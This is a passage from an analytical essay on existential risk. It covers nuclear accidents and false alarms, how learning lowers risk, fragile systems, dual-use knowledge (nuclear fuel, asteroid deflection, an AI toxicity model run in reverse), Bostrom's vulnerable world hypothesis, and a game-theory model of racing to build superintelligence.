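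The bomber near Thule had worked as a safeguard, and similar flights continued. On 21 January 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire near the base and the crew bailed out. The empty aircraft crashed about seven miles from the radar, as Mental Floss describes, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion close to the base could have cut off headquarters' contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as a Soviet attack would, so a flight meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused a much more convincing one.

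Sagan took the crash as his main case against relying on redundancy. In a summary of his research, he concludes that extra safety devices in complex organizations often create hidden ways for one cause to make several parts fail. He adds that failures spread quickly in tightly coupled systems, and that people protecting their own group's interests learn less from accidents than they should. These conclusions favour Perrow's theory over the reliability researchers'.

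The reliability researchers could reply that there was still no war. In 1980, a single faulty computer chip made American warning displays show random numbers of attacking missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Officers checked the original sensor data and found no launches. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, took a view between the two theories. He told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

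The evidence supports the first half of Brown's claim better than the second. Sagan's cases show that a careful, well-funded organization kept having accidents it had not foreseen. They can't show how often such accidents would lead to war, because none did, and either good safeguards or good luck could explain that. A false alarm during a severe crisis would also test the safeguards harder than most of these incidents did.

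Perrow himself came to think that it is hard for an accident to become a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but none was. A release becomes that deadly only if the wind is wrong, many people are nearby and they get no effective warning. A system in which accidents are inevitable may therefore never have a catastrophe.

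### What learning can achieve

Whether inevitable accidents add up to an inevitable catastrophe depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose that r₁ is the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first year, r₂ the chance in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 500 years it is below 1 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If people learn, so that the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the yearly risks never add up to more than 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 0.1. When yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is approximately e raised to minus their total, so humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, even though the risk would never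 reach zero.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by a hundredth each year | 53% | 37% |
| As in the second row, but a new technology with its own 1% risk arrives every ten years | 39% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for the error view. People in that world learn quickly about every technology they have, and each technology alone leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival. Yet they will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, because they keep adding new risks. To escape, they would have to use what they learned from earlier technologies to make later ones safer from the start, or stop introducing such dangerous technologies.

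Aviation shows that fast learning is possible. Airline deaths per passenger fell fiftyfold over 50 years, or roughly 7.5 per cent a year, which is close to the 10 per cent in the model. Some of the improvement came from reducing the complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow. He notes that jet engines are less complex than the piston engines they replaced, and that separation rules and narrow air routes loosened the coupling between aircraft.

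But airlines could learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people, because investigators could study the wreckage and manufacturers could change thousands of similar aircraft that were still flying. Even so, learning sometimes took several failures. Perrow describes how the cargo doors of DC-10 airliners blew open three times despite repeated warnings, and the third time everyone on board died. To avoid an existential catastrophe, people would have to learn from near misses and smaller accidents instead, and Sagan's research suggests that organizations don't do this reliably. The model's assumption that risk shrinks therefore needs separate evidence for each technology, since a good record in aviation doesn't show that the assumption holds for others.

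### The fragile world hypothesis

The model also assumes that systems don't become more fragile while people are learning. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim suggests that they might. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, but it doesn't require any single devastating invention. Technologies that are harmless on their own could lead to collapse because people come to depend on all of them at once.

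In the simplest case, a system fails if any of its components fails. If it has 100 components, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that the system fails that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Backups reduce this risk, but they help much less if they share a hidden weakness. Carmakers discovered such a weakness in 2011, when a tsunami in Japan closed a factory from which their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment. Manheim sees a similar dependence growing in farming. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, while a modern one may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers.

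Manheim thinks moderate efforts at safety could make a collapse worse. If companies spend enough to make failures rare but not enough to eliminate them, they get fewer warnings and keep building larger systems on top of weak ones. By the time something fails, the older equipment and the people who knew how to use it may be gone. Each company also has too little reason to prevent a collapse, because it can lose no more than its own business, however much damage its failure does to everyone else.

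Manheim says the hypothesis would fail if new technologies started to favour robustness over efficiency in all critical systems, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or if weaknesses became easy to find in advance. Computer networks are a partial counterexample because their designers planned for components to fail, though Manheim replies that such planning covers only the faults they expected.

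Perrow's later work gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis. He observed in 2001 that almost all systems that began complex and tightly coupled had become simpler or looser, although he also thought that risky systems had grown in number and size. Manheim's phrase about approaching certainty is also less informative than it sounds, because even a tiny risk approaches certainty over unlimited time if it never shrinks. To show that collapse is a serious danger within the next few centuries, he would need evidence that societies are becoming worse at recovering from large shocks. His examples show that modern economies have more shared weaknesses than their managers realize, but they do not measure whether recovery is getting worse.

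## Knowledge that serves good and harmful ends alike

Unlike Manheim's chains of suppliers and satellites, which would do harm by breaking down, a hydrogen bomb does harm when it works as designed. The physics behind it also gives people electricity and medical treatments. Nielsen claims that any deep enough understanding of reality, not just nuclear physics, is inherently dual use. This is the most general argument for the capability view, because if he is right, better science can't remove the danger and may add to it.

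### From control to dual use

Nielsen develops the argument with viruses, which doctors already use as treatments. Zolgensma, a gene therapy, uses an altered virus to deliver a working gene to children with spinal muscular atrophy, and T-VEC uses another to treat melanoma. To design better treatments of this kind, researchers need to learn what makes a virus spread, escape the immune system or cause deadly side effects. The argument then runs as follows:

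1. Science benefits people largely by giving them control over nature.
2. Control that can improve an outcome can usually make it worse as well. Someone who can lower the rate of deadly side effects can probably raise it.
3. The understanding behind this control favours neither use. The facts about how a virus enters a cell are the same for a doctor and a terrorist.
4. A deep enough understanding of nature therefore serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

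The second step of Nielsen's argument is the weakest. He compares it to a dial, in that people who learn to turn it one way can often turn it the other. He calls this a heuristic and points out that it doesn't directly fit nuclear weapons. A bomb depends on a chain reaction that runs away once enough material is in one place, not on turning up a process that was already useful. For such cases he relies on a broader reason, that deep understanding comes before all of its applications and nothing guarantees they will be good.

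Nielsen's main example is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also helped to produce nuclear weapons. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he wrote that people could not have had the benefits without the harm. By February 2026 he had softened this, writing only that it is hard to see how they could have. The later version is easier to defend, because governments could presumably have had computers and chosen not to build nuclear weapons. It is much less likely, though, that they could have had computers without anyone knowing how to build the weapons.

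Nielsen sees whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall as an empirical question about our universe, which logic can't settle. He thinks the evidence so far suggests that good and bad uses are thoroughly mixed. For existential risk, though, the worst application matters more than the average one, because a single discovery could be fatal even if nearly all the others did far more good than harm.

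Harmful applications can be hard to recognize early enough to avoid. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that the Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. A few decades earlier, almost nobody suspected that this could destroy a city. Even during the war, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

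### The hope for denatured fuel

After the first atomic bombs exploded, governments wanted to keep atomic energy and get rid of atomic weapons. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how to do this. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, chaired its board of consultants, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The board's report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that peaceful and military development are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Both start with uranium mines and then need either plants that concentrate uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, or reactors that turn uranium into plutonium. A country could therefore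 get most of the way to a bomb while producing electricity, and its neighbours could rely only on its promise to stop there.

The board didn't think inspections could solve this problem, because inspectors would have to find out what the operators of a legal plant intended to do with its products. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for.

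They also wanted to leave part of the industry to individual countries, which they hoped could use "denatured" fuel, made by mixing the explosive isotope of an element with another isotope of the same element. The isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them, but a reactor can still use the mixture. The board estimated that a country that seized the denatured fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

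This was the kind of solution one would expect on the error view, but it was incomplete even on paper. The safe reactors needed fuel from dangerous ones, and the board calculated that about half of all atomic power would have to come from plants that could also make bomb material.

Time magazine overstated the role of denaturing when it called it the "heart & soul" of the report, because the plan depended more on international ownership. On 9 April 1946, the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) carried a statement from twelve scientists, including Oppenheimer and Bethe, that denaturing alone could not make the world safe. In some cases denatured material would still explode, though much less effectively. A country would need one to three years to build plants that could reverse the process and make enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only months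 if it already had the plants.

The United States took a version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations later that year. It failed to win support, and an arms race followed, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. Denaturing has had mixed results, though it works fairly well for uranium. Most power reactors today use fuel with only a few per cent uranium-235, which would need further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. But a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the danger now lies in the plant.

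The results were worse for plutonium. According to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a weapon, though some are less convenient than others. In 1962 the United States tested a bomb made with British plutonium that the department describes as reactor-grade, the kind that power reactors usually produce. The department's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* adds that a weapons programme using such material would need expensive remote-controlled factories to protect its workers from radiation.

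The physicist Alexander DeVolpi is not convinced that this plutonium makes a practical weapon. He points to the secrecy around the 1962 test and thinks it far-fetched that any army would put poor material in its arsenal. The test is hard for outsiders to judge, because the department withholds both the yield and the exact mix of isotopes. An army with a supply of better plutonium would certainly use that instead, but a government or group with nothing else might accept an unreliable bomb.

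### Turning asteroids away, or towards Earth

Unlike nuclear energy, which began as a weapons project, asteroid deflection has a purely protective purpose. Yet in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994) argued that it could be more dangerous than the asteroids. (Carl Sagan is not the Scott Sagan who studied nuclear accidents.) They reasoned that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one onto such a course. They accepted that this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

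The idea was about thirty years old by then, but Carl Sagan made it famous as the "asteroid deflection dilemma". According to Skeptic magazine, Sagan compared it to the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve their health. The marsh had kept out their enemies, who then destroyed the city. The comparison is inexact because the Camarinans overlooked a side effect, whereas anyone developing asteroid deflection can know in advance that it might also be used to steer asteroids toward Earth.

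Even the search for dangerous asteroids is dual use on this argument. In 1994 astronomers knew of only about 100 kilometre-wide asteroids whose orbits crossed Earth's, and about one of them a century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it into the planet. Sagan and Ostro thought an attacker with a nearly complete catalogue might need only a few years to find one and send it to Earth.

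Sagan and Ostro compared the danger of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into Earth with the danger of a natural impact. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, and they put the odds of discovering one on a collision course during the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000. If deflection always worked, and a deliberate impact were as destructive as a natural one, having the technology ready would make people safer only if the chance of misuse were below 1 in 5,000 per century. Sagan and Ostro couldn't calculate that chance but thought it was probably much higher. They pointed to Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive.

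They advised carrying out the survey, which would cost about $300 million, and developing deflection only if the survey found a real threat. They expected many decades of warning, so waiting would have almost no downside. Comets are an exception, because those from the outer solar system may come with only a few months' warning. Comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger.

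Since then, astronomers have found most of the large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to change its orbit. Both parts of the technology therefore exist in an early form. In *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, explains why this does not worry it much. A defender can push an asteroid in any direction that misses Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target and may have to keep correcting the course. The attack would also take months or years, and other countries would see it and could push the asteroid away again. Anyone able to do this could also build a cheaper weapon that gives the enemy less warning.

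The argument about pushing the asteroid back doesn't fully answer Sagan and Ostro, because it assumes the defenders already have deflection technology. If one country developed it while the rest followed the advice to wait, no other country could push the asteroid back. The argument about cheaper weapons is stronger, because a major nuclear power has little use for a weapon that might also ruin its own territory, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would probably find biological weapons easier. Sagan and Ostro could reply that no other known method would let a small number of nuclear weapons destroy civilization. Founders Pledge also admits that military bureaucracies have sometimes built weapons of doubtful use, as the Soviet Union did with its strategic biological weapons.

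Founders Pledge seems right that the danger is low for now. Its reply shows that a dual-use technology may add very little to the danger people already face, though not that asteroid deflection has only one use. The dial in Nielsen's comparison may also be much harder to turn one way than the other, and with asteroids, causing an impact is harder than preventing one.

### A drug-design model in reverse

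In drug design, it can be easy both to avoid toxic molecules and to find them. Drug companies train AI models to predict toxicity so that they can avoid molecules with high scores. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a model, when set to look for toxic molecules instead, proposed about 40,000 candidates in six hours. The project began as a thought experiment, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

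The drug-design model is the closest match to Nielsen's second premise, and it is also a problem for Pinker's argument that engineers build safeguards into complex technology. A food processor still works with its guard removed, but the model's safeguard was its ability to predict toxicity, which is also what a poisoner would want. Removing that ability would have made the model worse at finding safe medicines.

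The number of candidates overstates the danger. They were predictions, and Urbina told Chemistry World that some would be false positives. A person would still have to make the substance and spread it. In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. As with asteroids, this objection concerns how much danger the technology adds and doesn't dispute that it has both good and harmful uses. Chemical weapons are also unlikely to cause extinction, since a poison doesn't multiply and pass from person to person as a virus does.

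### How much the two uses share

The three cases differ in how much the good and harmful uses have in common. They overlap least in Nielsen's own example. Transistors and nuclear weapons both depend on quantum mechanics, but making transistors doesn't bring a company any closer to making a bomb.

| Technology | What good and harmful uses share | Where they separate | What an attacker still needs |
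|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | The theory | Before anyone chooses materials or builds a factory | Bomb material and a weapons programme |
| Nuclear energy | The theory, the mines, the enrichment plants and some reactors | When operators enrich uranium further or divert plutonium | The ability to design and build a bomb |
| Asteroid deflection | The catalogue of orbits, the rockets and the means of pushing | In the direction of the push | Accurate aim and no interference for months or years |
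| Drug design with AI | The predictions of toxicity | In the choice of which molecules to look for | A way to make and spread the substance |

Governments can restrict a harmful use with little effect on a good one if the two separate early. For example, they can ban the sale of bomb parts without affecting computers. When the uses separate late, as in the other three cases, restricting the harmful use tends to limit the good one too. Applications that share a theory can therefore sometimes be restricted separately, and cases described as "inherently dual use" differ greatly in how much benefit a restriction would sacrifice.

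Nielsen wouldn't necessarily disagree, because his claim is about understanding, and he rejects the idea that people will inevitably invent everything they could. He argues that there are so many possible technologies that almost all will never exist, and that society's ideas and institutions influence which ones do. This makes his position less fatalistic than the word "inherent" suggests. But a society that declines to build a harmful device still knows how to build it, and so does everyone who reads its journals. It has to keep making the same choice for as long as the knowledge survives, and so do other societies.

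### Materials and skill

Knowing how a weapon works is rarely enough to make one. In the 1970s Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple he didn't want to describe it. Nielsen reports that this remark prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs for home-made weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. Nielsen thinks the main obstacle is getting uranium or plutonium, because the nuclear powers still control the supply fairly well.

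Barnard and colleagues had hoped the same obstacle would help. They wrote that if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, control would be vastly more difficult. But uranium was indispensable, and it occurs in high concentrations only in certain places. They knew of no way to reproduce on Earth the fusion that powers the sun, and thought people might never find one. Six years later the Ivy Mike test released energy from fusion, though in an explosion rather than the steady reaction they had in mind. Their main point about control still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and so needs uranium or plutonium.

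A lack of skill can be as much of an obstacle as a lack of material. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen quotes a historian's statement that the police found enough nerve agent in the cult's possession to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, a tiny fraction of what that quantity might suggest. This is a good reason not to treat a list of toxic molecules as a count of possible victims.

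These obstacles are the best evidence that dual-use knowledge need not lead to catastrophe, but they may not last, because people often have good reasons to remove them. In 1946 enrichment plants were enormous and used a lot of power. The board thought this would probably always be true, but warned that "it is not a law of nature". Centrifuges have since made enrichment far cheaper and the plants much smaller, which helps a government that wants a bomb as much as it helps companies that sell reactor fuel. A drug company likewise gains from any method that makes complicated molecules easier to produce. In such cases Nielsen's argument applies to the obstacle itself, and better knowledge weakens the protection that the error view might rely on.

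Some obstacles will remain even as knowledge grows. Progress in chemistry won't turn iron into a source of atomic energy, and aiming an asteroid at Earth will remain harder than making it miss. How long an obstacle lasts depends on whether physics imposes it or it is only a matter of cost and skill.

### Whether a technology is neutral

The title of Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* sums up the objection that a list of toxic molecules, like any capability, does no harm until somebody uses it, so the danger comes from people and not from technology.

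Joseph Pitt defends a general form of this claim, that technology is value-neutral because only people have values and they can use the same tool for opposite purposes. The political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues against this view. Later scholars have disputed its best-known example, in which low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches supposedly kept out buses and the poorer people who used them. The essay's claim that some technologies require a particular kind of authority is more relevant here. An atomic bomb, for example, is so deadly that even a democracy has to keep it under a strict chain of command. Pitt's side can answer that this requirement comes from people's wish not to die rather than from the bomb itself. That is true, but almost everyone shares this wish, so in practice the bomb's owners have little choice.

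The inspection scheme that Barnard and colleagues rejected illustrates Winner's claim. To make sure that nobody was diverting material from a peaceful industry, inspectors would have had to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. This surveillance would have followed from the decision to let each country run plants that could make bomb material, even though no one wanted it for its own sake.

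The capability view can hold even if Winner is wrong. Nielsen, who holds a version of it, calls scientific understanding "fundamentally value-free", which is close to Pitt's position. If a technology is neutral, the danger depends on the people who have it, so its neutrality is reassuring only if they can all be trusted or someone can stop those who can't. Hitler's 1945 order failed largely because the people around him did not carry it out, but he would not have needed their cooperation to use a weapon that one person could operate alone.

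## When many people can destroy, or are rewarded for taking the risk

If enough people could make a weapon that one person can operate alone, somebody would probably use it. This is the best-known danger in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis also covers disasters that nobody wants but that happen because governments or consumers gain by taking the risk.

### The urn of inventions

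Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. So far, people have drawn mostly white balls, some grey ones and no black ones. They keep drawing, and they can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

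The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Whether that ball would destroy civilization depends on what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
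- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the population dies or world output falls by half for a long time. In a world of 8 billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than twice the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but still far from extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and he thought a disaster on this scale would be enough. He also describes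 a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, which would need stronger evidence.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, each with an imaginary example. Only one of them clearly depends on a mistake.

| Bostrom's example | What happens | Has anyone made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | Among the many people who can make a bomb, some choose to use it | The attackers have not, but whoever published the method may have |
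| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | A state attacks because whoever strikes first survives | Not necessarily |
| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | A great many people each do slight damage for a small gain | Not necessarily |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | Yes, unless the experimenters judged a tiny risk correctly and were unlucky |

### Easy nukes

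In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines a world in which Szilard also realized that anyone could set one off with glass, metal and a battery.

Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Somebody might have published it in protest, and scientists abroad would eventually have discovered it anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed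 people for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

Better engineering would not have helped, because Szilard's physics would have been right and the bombs would have worked. The bombers would not have acted differently if they had understood the effects better. The best candidate for a mistake is the decision to publish. Bostrom and two colleagues have described a "unilateralist's curse", in which many people with good intentions each decide independently whether to do something risky. Even a very unwise act becomes likely, because only one of them has to misjudge the danger. If 100 physicists know a secret and each has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one will publish is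 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

A weapon can devastate civilization without being both extremely easy to make and extremely destructive. Bostrom imagines weapons that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon were a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it were a germ that could kill billions after one release, civilization would probably last only a few years. He notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, so the "apocalyptic residual" (people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves), or something close to it, is not purely imaginary.

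### The arithmetic of access

Suppose that N people can cause a disaster and that each has a chance q of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person does not cause it is 1 − q, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance of at least one disaster that year is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

The table starts with q at one in a million, then shows the effect of halving it. Halving the number of malicious people in the group would have the same effect.

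| People able to cause the disaster | Yearly chance of disaster | Yearly chance if q is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The risk depends on N × q, the average number of people who would cause the disaster in a year. Halving the number of malicious people halves the risk when this average is small, but when it is large, somebody else will almost certainly cause the disaster anyway. With 10 million capable people, halving q only doubles the typical wait for a disaster, from about 25 days to about 50.

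Bostrom also thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would achieve little, but for a different reason. He suggests it would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, and so how many malicious people it would take to devastate civilization. It might take one person with a deadly germ, or several hundred with easy nukes. He proposes treating each order of magnitude for the number needed as about equally likely.

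He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number to 4,000 would save civilization only if destroying it took between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. The range from 1 to 8,000 contains about 13 doublings, and the halving removes only the last, so the risk falls by about a thirteenth, or 8 per cent, which reproduces his figure. The result depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude, which expresses ignorance and is not based on measurement.

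Under both calculations, screening people could still help while a technology is new. If only the staff of certain laboratories can use it, N is small, and Bostrom thinks stricter checks on job applicants could make a real difference for the first few years.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017; journal version 2019), Sotos used the same arithmetic to estimate how long technical civilizations last. If E people can end civilization and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)ᴱʸ. This chance falls to one half after about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years, which is the median lifetime. For example, if 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance, the median is about 70 years. Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might have the ability, and got a median for humanity of decades to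 centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave.

Sotos also offered this as a reason why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, since hardly any would last long enough to spread through space. If half of them disappear in every median lifetime, only about one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 median lifetimes.

The formula is sound, but its inputs are doubtful. Being able to publish biomedical research is very different from being able to make a pathogen that ends civilization, and nobody is known to have made one. The model also assumes that the danger stays constant, so people never learn to defend themselves. Sotos's result is therefore more useful as a warning about what would follow if such a weapon became widely available than as a forecast of when humanity will end.

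### Careless people

Sotos's P includes people who set off a disaster by accident. Torres (2016) argued in *Who would destroy the world?* that such people might be more dangerous than terrorists. Torres imagined a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have a button that would destroy everything. If each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in a given decade, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

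A 1 per cent chance per decade means one slip in a thousand years, which would count as very careful in most jobs. To get the total risk down to 1 per cent per decade, each person would have to slip only about once in 500,000 years. An accidental press is clearly a mistake, but the error view's usual remedies would have to work almost perfectly, and it would be easier to take away most of the buttons. Torres also points out that good character doesn't seem to prevent accidents, so a world full of peaceful people could still destroy itself.

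Torres makes the more reassuring point that most terrorists would have no reason to cause human extinction. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could hardly have done by destroying global society. The people to worry about would be those with unusual aims, such as fanatics who believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, or people who think ending humanity would be the surest way to end suffering. So q should be far lower for extinction than for mass murder, and treating the two alike makes existential risk look larger than the evidence about terrorism supports.

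The assumption that people act independently could make the arithmetic wrong in either direction. One attack may inspire others, as Bostrom expects with easy nukes. Ability and motive may also go together less often than they would by chance, because someone who has spent ten years training as a biologist may have more to lose. In that case, multiplying the number of biologists by the average person's chance of becoming a mass murderer would overstate the danger.

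### When the damage pays

Only someone with very unusual values would make great personal sacrifices to blow up a city, but in Bostrom's other cases, ordinary motives are enough to lead people to act destructively.

In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the world is heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. A single driver who gave up their car would make almost no difference. Bostrom describes a general version in which some action saves a person a fraction X of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He guesses that an X of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. Even if people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, that would help only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

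A driver in this world could understand the science perfectly and still be right that one car makes no difference. Explaining the danger better would not be enough, though research might help by providing a substitute that people prefer. The replacements for CFCs worked partly this way, but governments also had to agree to use them.

Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario involves a few powerful states. From the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough well-hidden weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because submarines were hard to find. This gave both sides a strong reason not to attack. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and nuclear weapons were so fragile that one explosion could destroy others over a wide area. The side that struck first would then survive mostly intact, or at least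 believe it would. A government that only wanted to be left alone might attack because it feared its rival was about to, and the rival might have the same fear.

Reality may have come closer to this than people realized. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew "exactly where they were".

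### Racing without miscalculating

Competition can also lead careful people to accept a danger that they would all rather avoid. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rivals who must each choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, and on whether the potential harm from a misaligned superintelligence exceeds what a rival expects to gain from racing. The model has four cases. In one, both rivals find it rational to pause. In another, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the rivals are nearly level. In a third, the obstacle is coordination, which requires the rivals to trust each other. The fourth is lopsided, and safety matters there mainly because it limits capability.

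Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If one or both countries race, there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. If both wait, nothing changes. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each country's average result is then as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −14.5 |
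| Country races | +4.5 | −5 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Without either miscalculating, both therefore race and get −5, although each would have got 0 if both had waited.

If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a country that races alone gets −12, so it would prefer to wait as long as its rival waits. If the rival races, joining in gives −20 and staying out gives −28, so each country's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to wait. But if each country that races adds a separate 20 per cent risk, joining a race gives −36, which is worse than the −28 from staying out, so both countries wait even if they don't trust each other.

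Better evidence can therefore stop some races. If two governments put the risk at 5 per cent when it is really 20, they are racing partly because of a mistake, and better evidence could give them a reason to negotiate. This partly supports the error view. But if the risk really is 5 per cent, better evidence will only confirm that each should race. To stop, they would need an agreement that both could enforce, or a change in what the winner gains and the loser loses.

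### Castle Bravissimo

Bostrom's case of "Castle Bravissimo", named after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, combines ignorance with competition. In this hypothetical world, an atomic bomb really could ignite the atmosphere, and physicists could easily overlook the fact. The first nuclear test in 1945 would then have ended life on Earth, in what looks like a pure accident.

Bostrom then supposes that the physicists had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and knew that settling the matter would take another ten years of study. The leaders of the American project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead with the test. If it had then destroyed the world, ignorance would have been part of the cause, but the leaders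 would have known that more study could remove it, and competition would have left them no time for that study.

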